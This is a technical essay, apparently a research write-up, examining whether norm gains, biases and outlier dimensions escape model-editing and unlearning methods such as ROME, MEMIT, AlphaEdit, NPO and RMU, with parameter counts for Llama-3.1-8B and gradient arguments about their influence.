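# Does Parameter Count Mislead Safety Edits? Norms, Biases and Outlier Dimensions in Model Editing and Unlearning

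## What are norms, biases and outlier dimensions, and how few parameters do they hold?

Model editing and unlearning change a trained language model so that it no longer states a certain fact or has a certain ability, without retraining it from scratch. Both adjust the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how it processes text. Developers use these methods to remove private data and copyrighted passages. Safety researchers hope to use them to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more harmful.

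Nearly all of a model's parameters are in large tables of numbers called weight matrices, and many editing and unlearning methods change only those. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8.03 billion parameters, an edit could rewrite every matrix and still leave 266,240 parameters exactly as they were after training. That is only about one parameter in 30,000, but these parameters have an unusual role, so their number may not reflect their importance. Nobody appears to have tested directly whether removed behavior comes back through them when everything else is held fixed.

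### Inside a transformer

Llama-3.1-8B, like almost every current language model, is a transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token in an embedding table. Each vector is a list of 4,096 numbers, or coordinates. The vector then passes through 32 layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, an output head turns the residual stream into a score for every token that could come next.

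A layer has two blocks, or sublayers. The attention block carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes a query for the current token and a key and a value for every token so far, compares the query with each key, and adds up the values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. In this model, 32 heads do this in parallel. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each token separately. It expands the token's vector to 14,336 numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function, and shrinks the result back to 4,096.

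Weight matrices do most of this work. A matrix W with m rows and n columns turns a vector x of n numbers into m new ones, each a weighted sum of all the inputs. Some models then add a bias b, a learned constant for each output:

$$y = Wx + b$$

The weight matrix holds far more parameters than the bias. A matrix that expands 4,096 numbers to 14,336 holds 58.7 million weights, while a bias for the same step would hold 14,336. The bias is also the only part of the formula that doesn't depend on the input, so when x is zero, the output is b.

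### What a norm layer computes

Because every layer adds to the residual stream, its numbers can drift to very different sizes. Norm layers bring them back to a standard size. The older kind, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean μ of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation σ, and then applies two learned numbers per coordinate, a gain γ and a bias β:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta_i$$

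Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, guessed that the subtraction contributed little, and dropped it. Their RMSNorm divides by the root mean square alone:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i}{\text{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \text{RMS}(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_j x_j^2}$$

RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm in tests and cut running time by 7 to 64 percent, depending on the model. According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), most open-weight language models released after 2023 use RMSNorm, including the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families. RMSNorm has a gain but no bias, so each norm layer in these models holds half as many parameters as a LayerNorm layer with both.

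For example, with every gain at 1, where training starts, and every bias at 0, RMSNorm divides the vector (3, 4, 0, 0) by 2.5 and returns (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0). LayerNorm returns roughly (0.70, 1.26, −0.98, −0.98), because it subtracts the mean before dividing. If training then changes the first gain to 0.5, the first output halves in both cases and the others stay the same. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the division in RMSNorm puts every vector on a sphere, and that the gains stretch this sphere into an ellipsoid.

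Two consequences matter for editing. The first is that a norm layer discards the overall size of its input, so the next block receives the same input even if the whole residual stream is doubled. This is not perfectly exact, because real code adds a tiny constant under the square root, but *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) found that the constant changed the result by less than one part in a billion in the models studied there.

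A gain also acts on whole columns of a matrix. When a matrix W follows a norm layer, multiplying coordinate i by its gain gives the same output as multiplying column i of W by that gain. In Llama-3.1-8B, two MLP matrices receive the normalized vector, so a single gain rescales the input to 28,672 weights. Conversely, scaling those columns can reproduce any change to the gain, unless the gain was zero to begin with. A method that leaves the gains alone can therefore still make nearly all the same changes in principle, though it may not find them in practice.

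### Where norms sit, and which models keep biases

Transformers come in two basic layouts. Singhal and Kim (2025), in *Impact of Layer Norm on Memorization and Generalization in Transformers*, write them side by side. A pre-norm model normalizes what goes into each block:

$$x' = x + \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(x)), \qquad y = x' + \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(x'))$$

A post-norm model normalizes after adding the block's output:

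$$x' = \text{Norm}(x + \text{Attention}(x)), \qquad y = \text{Norm}(x' + \text{MLP}(x'))$$

The original transformer and BERT, Google's 2018 text encoder, are post-norm. GPT-2 and Llama are pre-norm, mainly because that layout trains more stably. The effect of a gain differs greatly between the two layouts. In BERT, the residual stream itself passes through the gains and biases twice per layer, which affects everything later in the network. In Llama, the norm layer works on a copy of the stream, so a gain directly changes the input to one block, or to the output head in the case of the final norm, and leaves the stream itself unscaled. Findings about BERT's norm parameters may therefore not carry over to Llama.

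Some newer models place their norms differently. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, normalize each block's output before adding it to the stream. Google's Gemma 3 normalizes both the input and the output. Several families also use QK-norm, an extra RMSNorm on the queries and keys inside attention. The table draws on three comparisons of open-weight designs: *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026), which compares the reference code line by line with Llama's; *Cracks in the Foundation* (Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues, 2026); and *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (Raschka, 2025).

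| Model | Norm on the block's | QK-norm | Biases in attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | input | no | none |
| Qwen2 | input | no | query, key, value |
| Qwen3 | input | yes | none |
| OLMo 2, Olmo 3 | output | yes | none |
| Gemma 3 | input and output | yes | none |
| gpt-oss | input | no | yes, plus one per head in the softmax |

Language models have mostly dropped biases, and those that remain are mainly in attention. Alibaba's *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) explains that the team removed biases from most layers but kept them on queries, keys and values to help the model handle texts longer than those in training. Qwen3 later dropped these biases and adopted QK-norm. Among models often used in experiments, *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) lists Qwen2-7B and Pythia-1B as having them and Llama and Mistral as lacking them. Raschka notes that GLM-4.5 also keeps attention biases.

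Some of these biases may have no effect. Raschka, in *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss*, cites a proof that the key bias is redundant. The key bias adds the same amount to a query's match with every token, and the softmax, which turns these matches into proportions, cancels any amount common to all of them. This argument is weaker for models that rotate queries and keys according to position, as Qwen and gpt-oss do, because the added amount then varies with distance.

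The extra softmax bias in gpt-oss, OpenAI's pair of open-weight models, has a clearer function. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes it as a learned term in the softmax denominator that lets an attention head attend to no token. Each head has one such bias, for a total of 2,304 in gpt-oss-120b, and each can reduce its entire head's output.

Türkoğlu notes that Gemma, unlike Llama, stores each norm weight as the gain minus 1. Setting a stored weight to zero therefore zeroes out a coordinate in Llama but returns the gain to 1 in Gemma, so an ablation (setting chosen parameters to zero to see what depends on them) tests different things in the two models.

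The normalizing step is also distinct from its learned gains. Bertsch and colleagues trained 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same data with small differences in design. Replacing Olmo 3's QK-norm and output norms with plain pre-norm raised its score on HELMET, a test of long-text processing, by 6 points. Adding both features to the Llama 3 design lowered its score by 3.8 points. So normalization choices can change what a model is able to do. But those runs changed where the model divides by a vector's size, and did so for the whole of training, so they don't show how much the particular values of the gains matter in a finished model.

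### The count for Llama-3.1-8B

The dimensions in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) are enough to work out where the 8B model's parameters are. The model has 32 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates, and an inner MLP width of 14,336. Its 32 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values, so the key and value matrices are each a quarter the size of the query matrix. Each MLP block has three matrices, two that expand the vector and one that shrinks it. The vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, and the embedding table and the output head are separate matrices.

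| Part | Calculation | Parameters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP matrices | 32 × 3 × 4,096 × 14,336 | 5,637,144,576 | 70% |
| Attention matrices | 32 × (2 × 4,096 × 4,096 + 2 × 4,096 × 1,024) | 1,342,177,280 | 17% |
| Embeddings and output head | 2 × 128,256 × 4,096 | 1,050,673,152 | 13% |
| Norm gains | 65 × 4,096 | 266,240 | 0.0033% |

The model has 65 norm layers, two in each of its 32 transformer layers and one before the output head. The total parameter count is 8,030,261,248, which agrees with the 8.03 billion that *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists for the model. Llama has no biases in its linear layers, so the norm gains are the only small components in the count. At two bytes each, they would take up about half a megabyte of a 16-gigabyte file.

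Llama omits some small components that other models include, but adding them would still leave all the small components with less than a hundredth of one percent of the parameters. Using LayerNorm, with a bias for every gain, would add 266,240 parameters to a model of these dimensions. Biases on queries, keys and values, as in Qwen2, would add 6,144 per layer, or 196,608 in total. Common implementations of QK-norm share one head-sized gain vector across all heads, as *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) points out, so with heads of 128 numbers it would add only 8,192.

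The share also falls as models grow. Widening the residual stream adds gains, but it usually lengthens both sides of a weight matrix, so the matrices grow faster. Llama 3's largest version has about 4.1 million gains, or 0.0010% of its 405 billion parameters. The share is even smaller in gpt-oss-120b, because each of its 36 layers has 128 alternative MLPs, called experts, behind a single norm layer. The norms in front of its blocks hold 207,360 gains, or 0.00018% of its 116.8 billion parameters.

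### Outlier dimensions

Outlier dimensions, the last of the small components, are coordinates of the residual stream that are far larger than the rest, at the same position in layer after layer. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) gave a working definition for BERT-type models. A coordinate counts as an outlier if, in at least half of the layers, its gain and bias in the layer's final norm both lie at least three standard deviations from the mean. BERT-base has two outliers among its 768 coordinates, numbers 308 and 381. Each has one gain and one bias in each of the 12 layers, which makes 48 parameters in total, and zeroing them badly damages the model.

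The thresholds are a rule of thumb, and Kovaleva and colleagues had to loosen them for BERT-large and for RoBERTa, a retrained relative of BERT. The positions of the outliers can differ even between models with the same architecture, as they do in two published versions of BERT-base, so a researcher has to find them separately in each trained model.

"Outlier" can refer to a weight or an activation. An outlier weight is an unusually large stored parameter, which stays the same whatever text the model receives. An outlier activation is an unusually large value that a coordinate takes while the model processes a particular token. In BERT, outlier weights can produce outlier activations because each layer's output comes directly from a norm layer, where a large gain or bias produces a large value. Up to 95% of the tokens that Kovaleva and colleagues examined had abnormally large values at the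 outlier coordinates.

GPT-2's layers instead end with an MLP matrix, where the same team found a similar pattern. So in a pre-norm model, the weights behind an outlier dimension may well lie inside a matrix, where an ordinary edit can change them, with only the gains that later rescale that coordinate lying outside.

A large activation also affects the other coordinates, because the norm layer divides them all by their root mean square. Suppose 4,095 coordinates have size 1 and one has size 200. The root mean square is then about 3.3, so normalization shrinks the ordinary coordinates to about 0.3. Changing the outlier's size therefore rescales every other coordinate that the next block receives.

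### Editing, unlearning and relearning

Model editing in the narrow sense changes one fact or behavior. If a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", an editor might alter its weights so it answers "Rome", then check that it still places the Louvre in Paris.

Unlearning has a harder target, a model that behaves as if it had never seen certain data or never had a certain capability. Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, state the usual objective as a balance between two losses:

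$$\min_\theta\; \{-L_f(\theta) + \lambda L_r(\theta)\}$$

Here L_f is the model's error on the forget set, the examples whose influence should be removed, and the minus sign makes training increase this error. L_r is the error on the retain set, the examples on which the model should perform as well as before, and λ sets the weight of L_r. θ is the model's parameters. The formula doesn't restrict θ to matrices, so a developer who leaves out the norms makes that choice separately.

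TOFU, a widely used benchmark, contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. A researcher first trains a model on all 4,000 pairs, then might use the 400 pairs about 20 of the authors as the forget set and the pairs about the other 180 as the retain set. Because the authors never existed, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else.

A model that fails those 400 questions may have lost the answers, or it may still hold them in a form that ordinary questions no longer bring out. The relearning test is meant to distinguish these cases. The researcher briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model, for instance on a handful of the forgotten pairs, and then asks about the rest. If the model then gives answers that were not in the new training, and a model that never saw the authors can't give them after the same training, some of the old knowledge must have survived.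 The test doesn't show which weights held it.

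## Which parameters do editing and unlearning methods change, and why?

The best-known editing methods all change the matrices that project an MLP's hidden vector back to the width of the residual stream. Unlearning methods vary more. Some train every parameter, including norm gains, while others train only a few matrices. RMU exists in both forms under the same name. Developers rarely cite parameter count as the reason for these choices.

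### Editing facts: ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, retrieves a fact such as which city the Space Needle is in. They ran each prompt three times. In the first run, they saved the model's internal vectors without changing anything. In the second, they added noise to the tokens naming the subject, which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. In the third, they kept the noise but restored some of the saved vectors to measure how much of the lost probability returned.

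The team ran this procedure, called causal tracing, on over 1,000 facts. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the MLP outputs at that token over ten consecutive layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while doing the same with attention outputs recovered only 1.6. The team concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about a subject.

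Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the MLP's second matrix W as the lookup table. The inner vector k is a key that identifies the subject, and the output v = Wk is a value that carries what the model knows about it. (These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention.) To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first finds the key k\* by averaging the inner vector at the last token of "Space Needle" over texts with different random openings. It then uses gradient descent to find an output v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a". No weight has moved yet. The last step looks for a new matrix that returns v\* for k\* and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible, and a formula gives the answer directly:

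$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

C, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which directions ordinary keys tend to take. As a toy case, let W and C both be the 2 × 2 identity matrix. To make the key (1, 0) return (0, 1), the formula adds (−1, 1) to W's first column. The second column stays the same, so the key (0, 1) still returns (0, 1).

In GPT-2 XL this matrix has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, so editing one fact can change about 10 million weights, each slightly. ROME's equations include the norm layer, because the MLP computes the key from a normalized vector, but ROME doesn't change the layer's gains or biases. The equations omit the MLP's biases, although GPT-2 has them.

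Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the idea to thousands of facts at once with a method called MEMIT. ROME demands that the new key return exactly the new value. According to *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026), thousands of such demands would probably conflict or badly damage the model. MEMIT therefore only minimizes the total squared error over old and new pairs, and *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out that this relaxation is what gives a one-step formula for a whole batch:

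$$\Delta = R K_1^{T}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{T})^{-1}$$

The columns of K₁ are the new keys, R is the gap between the values they should return and the values they return now, and C₀ corresponds to C. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, these are layers 3 to 8. MEMIT makes a sixth of the required change in the first of these layers, a fifth of what remains in the next, and so on. It recomputes the keys after each layer because every edit changes the inputs to later layers. The six edited matrices hold about 400 million weights. After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7 percent of the time, compared with 21.0 percent when ROME edited one fact at a time.

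AlphaEdit keeps the target and adds a restriction. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collected keys for 100,000 Wikipedia facts and found the directions that those keys hardly use. A projection matrix P then confines the edit to these directions:

$$(W+\Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

K₀ holds the keys to preserve, so the edited matrix returns the same values for them as before. The match is approximate because AlphaEdit treats a direction as unused when its eigenvalue is at or below 0.01. After 2,000 sequential edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, AlphaEdit had a success rate of 98.9 percent on a test of false facts, compared with 65.7 percent for MEMIT.

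*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies MEMIT to models that write by filling in masked tokens, and still edits the same MLP matrix that MEMIT was designed to edit in autoregressive models.

Rescaling a matrix's columns can imitate a new gain only if the matrix directly follows the norm layer. The matrix that ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit edit comes later, after the MLP's first matrix and a nonlinear function, so in general the edit can't reproduce the effect of a different gain on the block. It can only compensate for that effect on the keys used to compute it.

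### Unlearning by training: gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and RMU

Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, uses only the forget-set term of the usual objective. A common variant, gradient difference, also uses the retain-set term. The forget-set error has no upper limit, so training can keep increasing it until the model breaks down.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) puts a brake on this by comparing the model with a copy from before unlearning. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, write its loss as

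$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where π_θ(y|x) is the current model's probability of giving the unwanted answer y to the prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the old copy's. If r is the ratio of the two, the training pressure on an answer is proportional to 2r^β / (1 + r^β). It starts at 1. With β = 0.1, the value Choi and colleagues used, it falls to 0.18 once the answer is ten billion times less likely than before. That sounds extreme, but a long answer gets there if each of 33 tokens becomes half as likely.

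SimNPO drops the old copy and divides by the length of the answer instead. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, a test of whether unlearning changes the weights that hold the data, give its loss as

$$L_{\text{SimNPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\delta\right)\right]$$

Here σ is the logistic function, |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, and δ is an optional margin. The loss again pushes the answer's probability down less as the answer becomes unlikely, but the push now depends on the probability per token, so the loss treats long and short answers more evenly.

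These losses don't refer to particular parameters, so a developer can apply them to a few matrices or to the whole model. Bao, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers*, say that such methods mostly update all parameters. In that case, the trainable set includes the norm gains and any biases. The claim that unlearning methods skip these small components is therefore wrong for a large and popular group of methods, at least in terms of which parameters they are set to train.

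RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) works on the residual stream rather than on the answers. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, state its loss:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left\|h^{(\ell)}_\theta(x)-c\,u\right\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left\|h^{(\ell)}_\theta(x)-h^{(\ell)}_0(x)\right\|^2$$

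h^(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ, u is a random direction chosen once, c sets how far along it to go, and the subscript 0 marks the original model. The first term drives text from the forget set toward a meaningless vector, and the second keeps other text where it was. The choice of c is delicate. Dang and colleagues found that when the forget-set vectors are already longer than c, as tends to happen in middle and late layers, the first term fails to converge. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, ties c to the length of those vectors.

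RMU was introduced with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The version used for WMDP trains only a few MLP matrices. Choi and colleagues instead made all transformer parameters trainable, which they say follows the official release. The label "RMU" in a results table is therefore not enough to tell whether the normalization gains were trainable.

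Even the unrestricted version can leave some parameters unchanged. Choi and colleagues computed the forget term at the seventh block. If the retain term uses the same layer, as in the formula above, the loss doesn't depend on anything after that block, so the gradient for every later parameter is zero. The gains in all the later norm layers, including the final one before the output head, then stay the same even if the settings allow them to change.

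### Restricting the update: LoRA, MAPE-Unlearn and MemFlex

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a general way to make fine-tuning cheap, and developers can combine it with any of the losses above. It freezes the original weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

$$W' = W + BA$$

A rank-8 adapter for one of Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 × 14,336 MLP matrices has 147,456 trainable parameters, compared with 58.7 million in the full matrix. A low-rank adapter would save nothing on a gain vector, which has only one dimension. The standard setup puts adapters on linear layers and freezes all other parameters, including norms and biases.

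Before unlearning starts, MAPE-Unlearn, by Bao and colleagues, chooses which attention heads and MLP filters to train. A filter is one unit of the MLP's inner vector with the weights attached to it. The method scores each head and filter using its gradient on the forget set and an estimate of how sharply the retain-set loss would change if it were modified. A greedy search then swaps heads and filters in and out of the selection within each layer. The team usually froze 90 percent of them. On a TOFU test with 5 percent of the authors to forget, NPO with this restriction scored 0.27 on forget quality, where 1 means statistically indistinguishable from a model that never saw those authors. Ordinary NPO scored 0.0014, with about the same overall utility.

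The norms are not among the candidate modules. Bao and colleagues give the number of modules in BERT-base as 37,000, and heads and filters alone account for that number, since 12 layers with 12 heads and 3,072 filters each make 37,008. Each filter in BERT has its own bias, which could train along with it, but a norm gain rescales the input to all the heads or filters, so it doesn't belong to any single one.

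MemFlex also selects which modules to update before unlearning. According to Boglioni and colleagues, it compares gradients to find modules where the knowledge to remove and the knowledge to keep diverge, and updates only those. It could select a norm layer only if norm layers count as modules.

| Method | Parameters it changes | Norms and biases included? |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | Output matrix of one MLP | No |
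| MEMIT | Output matrices of several MLPs | No |
| AlphaEdit | MLP output matrices, in unused directions | No |
| Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO | Usually all parameters | Usually, in principle |
| RMU, WMDP version | A few MLP matrices | No |
| RMU, as Choi and colleagues ran it | All trainable, but no gradient reaches later layers | Only up to the chosen layer |
| LoRA with any loss | Adapters on linear layers | Not in the standard setup |
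| MAPE-Unlearn | Selected heads and MLP filters | Norms are not candidates; biases of selected units could be |
| MemFlex | Modules selected by gradient | Depends on the candidate modules |

### The reasons for leaving them out

None of the six papers discussed here, including the one by Choi and colleagues, gives parameter count as its reason for skipping the norms. The ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit papers justify their choice of target on other grounds. Fang and colleagues even describe editing as adjusting "a small subset of parameters", which makes a low count sound like an advantage. Bao and colleagues do cite counts, but to argue that 37,000 modules are easier to search than 110 million separate parameters. Boglioni and colleagues leave normalization layers out of both their training masks and their score for how precisely a method hits its target, and give no reason. Parameter count may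 still be an unstated reason, as the idea that large layers must dominate what a model learns is common.

The editing papers' stated reason for changing MLPs is that MLPs store facts. Causal tracing partly supports this, but it is weak evidence that the norms don't, because none of these studies tested them. Meng and colleagues compared MLP outputs with attention outputs. Each MLP output already reflects the norm layer before it, so restoring that output also restores the norm's contribution. MEMIT excluded the norms before tracing began. The team says it narrowed its focus to MLPs because of earlier work on key-value memories, and then used tracing to choose the layers.

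There is also a more technical reason to edit weight matrices rather than normalization gains. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which tries ROME on an architecture without attention, repeats ROME's premise that any linear transformation can act as a key-value memory. Multiplying by gains is also a linear transformation, so a formula can solve for new gains, but they can store very little. Gain i must turn coordinate i of the key into coordinate i of the value, so a single key-value pair already fixes it, and a second pair would generally need a different gain. Llama's MLP output matrix, in contrast, can map up to 14,336 independent keys to their chosen values at once, and AlphaEdit depends on some of those directions being free.

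Biases are even less suited to factual edits. A bias adds the same vector for every token, so a bias that pushed the Space Needle toward Paris would push everything else toward Paris too. I think this is the best argument for leaving small components out of factual edits. It is based on what those components can compute, and their parameter count matters only indirectly. The argument applies much less to unlearning, where the target may be a whole field of knowledge and the developer doesn't need to single out one subject.

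Instability would be a sensible reason not to edit gains, since a single gain affects so many weights, but none of the six papers gives this reason. MEMIT does address robustness, but it does so by spreading the change over more layers.

Software is also part of the reason, because norm gains can stay fixed without anyone deciding against training them. Hugging Face's PEFT library, a common way to run LoRA, freezes biases unless the user changes a setting, and norm gains unless the user lists them as trainable. Some newer optimizers are built for matrices. The *Spectral Unlearning* algorithm loops over weight matrices and computes each update from the singular vectors of the gradient, and Choi and colleagues use a conventional optimizer, AdamW, for the embeddings. The printed algorithm has no step for norm gains.

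### Trainable gains that don't move

Rounding can also leave the gains unchanged even when a developer includes them in the update. Many models store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only about two or three significant decimal digits. The gap between neighboring values grows with the size of the number, from about 0.00012 near 0.02 to 0.0039 just below 1.

AdamW makes this matter, because its steps don't grow with the parameter. Choi and colleagues show that without its running averages and weight decay, AdamW moves every parameter by the learning rate, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. A typical weight of 0.02 and a gain of 1 therefore take steps of about the same absolute size. Suppose that size is 0.00001, that every step goes the same way, and that the software adds up the steps in a 32-bit copy before rounding to bf16. The stored value changes once the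 total passes half a gap:

| Starting value | Gap to the next bf16 value | Steps before the stored value changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | about 6 |
| 0.3 | 0.0020 | about 100 |
| 1, moving down | 0.0039 | about 200 |
| 1, moving up | 0.0078 | about 390 |

Without the 32-bit copy, the software rounds the parameters after every step. A gain of 1 or a weight of 0.02 then never changes, however long the training lasts. Only weights smaller than about 0.004 change.

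Real unlearning runs are short enough for this to matter. Choi and colleagues trained for 13 to 250 steps in bf16 mixed precision, which normally includes a 32-bit copy of the parameters. Their learning rate rose to a peak during the first tenth of training and then fell to zero, averaging about half the peak. They report the best peak rate for AdamW in 18 settings, covering three losses, two models and three sizes of forget set. Multiplying half of each peak by the number of steps gives the farthest a parameter could move if every step went the same way. In 17 of the 18 settings, that distance is too short to change a stored gain of 1. The exception is NPO on the 3-billion-parameter model with the largest forget set, where the gain could decrease but not increase. One of the 17 falls just short, and the gain might change there too because AdamW's steps sometimes exceed the learning rate.

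The calculation assumes a gain of 1, where training starts, but gains can end up elsewhere, and smaller ones change sooner. A developer who saves the 32-bit copy also keeps the small changes, though they are slight. With gradient difference on the 1-billion-parameter model and the largest forget set, a parameter could move by at most about 0.0006, which is 3 percent of a weight of 0.02 and 0.06 percent of a gain of 1. A researcher can check what happened in a particular model by comparing its stored gains before and after unlearning.

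## What does parameter count say about influence, and what does it miss?

A mathematical argument and some good experiments support the rule that bigger layers matter more. The rule holds when training has to send information somewhere new, but it can fail when a change only has to strengthen or weaken an existing signal, because a single gain can scale the effect of thousands of weights at once.

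### The case for counting parameters

The argument appears in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an AI company's study of when low-rank adapters learn as well as full fine-tuning. Suppose a model takes one small training step on example j. Its prediction on another example i then changes roughly in proportion to the dot product of the two examples' gradients:

$$K(i,j) = g_i \cdot g_j = \sum_p g_{i,p}\, g_{j,p}$$

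Here g_{i,p} is the rate at which the log-probability of the correct token in example i changes with parameter p, and K is the empirical neural tangent kernel. The sum has one term for each parameter, so a layer with more parameters usually contributes more to it. If all the terms were about the same size, each part's share of the kernel would equal its share of the parameters, which is 0.0033 percent for the norm gains of Llama-3.1-8B.

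The idea comes from Malladi and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. The kernel describes fine-tuning well only if the output changes almost linearly with the parameters and the gradients stay nearly constant throughout. When the team fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 14 classification tasks, with 16 or 64 examples per class, 8 of the tasks consistently met both conditions. Neither study tested unlearning, which can move a model much further from its starting parameters.

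Thinking Machines supports the argument by comparing adapters on Llama-3.1-8B. Rank-256 adapters on the attention matrices have about 0.25 billion parameters, and rank-128 adapters on the MLP matrices have about 0.24 billion. The MLP adapters learned much better, and adding attention adapters to them didn't help further. The team saw the same pattern in a mixture-of-experts model from the Qwen3 family, on a small reasoning dataset, and in reinforcement learning on math problems.

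This is consistent with counting parameters, even though the two sets of adapters were about the same size. Malladi and colleagues proved that, when fine-tuning follows the kernel, an adapter of sufficient rank has nearly the same kernel as the full matrix it modifies. This is because the adapter's gradient starts out as a random projection of the matrix's gradient, and random projections roughly preserve dot products. The relevant count is therefore the number of weights in the matrix under the adapter, and the MLP matrices have 4.2 times as many weights as the attention matrices.

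Still, MLP and attention blocks have different functions, and the MLP adapters may have performed better because of what MLPs compute rather than how large they are. The experiment can't distinguish between the two, and Thinking Machines offers the kernel only as a possible explanation.

The company also found that adapters on all the weight matrices matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets. Full fine-tuning normally trains the norm gains and standard adapters don't, so the adapter runs apparently lost nothing by leaving the gains alone. This is good evidence that training the matrices can be enough without training the gains, but it doesn't measure how much changing the gains alone could do.

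### One gain against 28,672 weights

Because each gain scales a whole column of the matrix W that follows it, the gains γ can merge into that matrix, an operation known as folding:

$$W(\gamma \odot \hat{x}) = \big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\big)\,\hat{x}$$

Here x̂ is the normalized vector, ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and diag(γ) is the matrix with the gains on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes folding for LayerNorm too, where the norm's bias β also moves into the next layer and changes that layer's bias from b to b + Wβ.

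Folding is routine in some fields. *ConQuR* (2026), a method for running models with fewer bits per number, rotates the residual stream. Unequal gains would interfere with the rotation, so the method first folds them into the adjacent matrices, which leaves the model's output unchanged.

Each gain in front of a Llama-3.1-8B MLP scales 28,672 weights. To compare the gain's gradient with theirs, take one token and one coordinate i. Let w_k be the weight that carries this coordinate to output k, and let e_k be the derivative of the loss with respect to that output, called the error below. The coordinate adds w_k γ x̂_i to output k, so the chain rule gives

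$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = e_k\,\gamma\,\hat{x}_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \gamma} = \hat{x}_i \sum_k e_k w_k$$

With a gain of 1, the input x̂_i cancels out of the ratio of squared gradients:

$$\frac{(\partial L/\partial\gamma)^2}{\sum_k (\partial L/\partial w_k)^2} = \frac{\left(\sum_k e_k w_k\right)^2}{\sum_k e_k^2} = \|w\|^2\cos^2\theta$$

Here θ is the angle between the list of weights and the list of errors. If the two lists are unrelated, the products e_k w_k mostly cancel, and the ratio is about the square of a typical weight, which is 0.0004 for weights of typical size 0.02. If the errors are proportional to the weights, the products all have the same sign, and the ratio reaches its maximum of 28,672 × 0.0004, about 11.5.

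The unrelated case arises when the coordinate's information has to go to different places. A gain can't redirect it, so training will mostly change the weights. By parameter count, the gain is 1/28,672 of the weights, or 0.000035. This is lower than 0.0004, but both figures are negligible, so parameter count is a fair guide here. The aligned case arises when the coordinate's existing contribution has to grow or shrink. The gain then has a larger squared gradient than all 28,672 weights together, and parameter count is badly wrong.

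A whole norm layer is unlikely to reach the maximum, because each token has only one list of errors and all 4,096 columns of weights would have to be parallel to it. If the weights are random with size 0.02 and the coordinates are equal in size, the gains' total squared gradient is at most about 0.5 percent of the matrices' total. Trained matrices aren't random, so the gains' share could be higher, but it is more plausible that a few gains are influential than that all 4,096 are.

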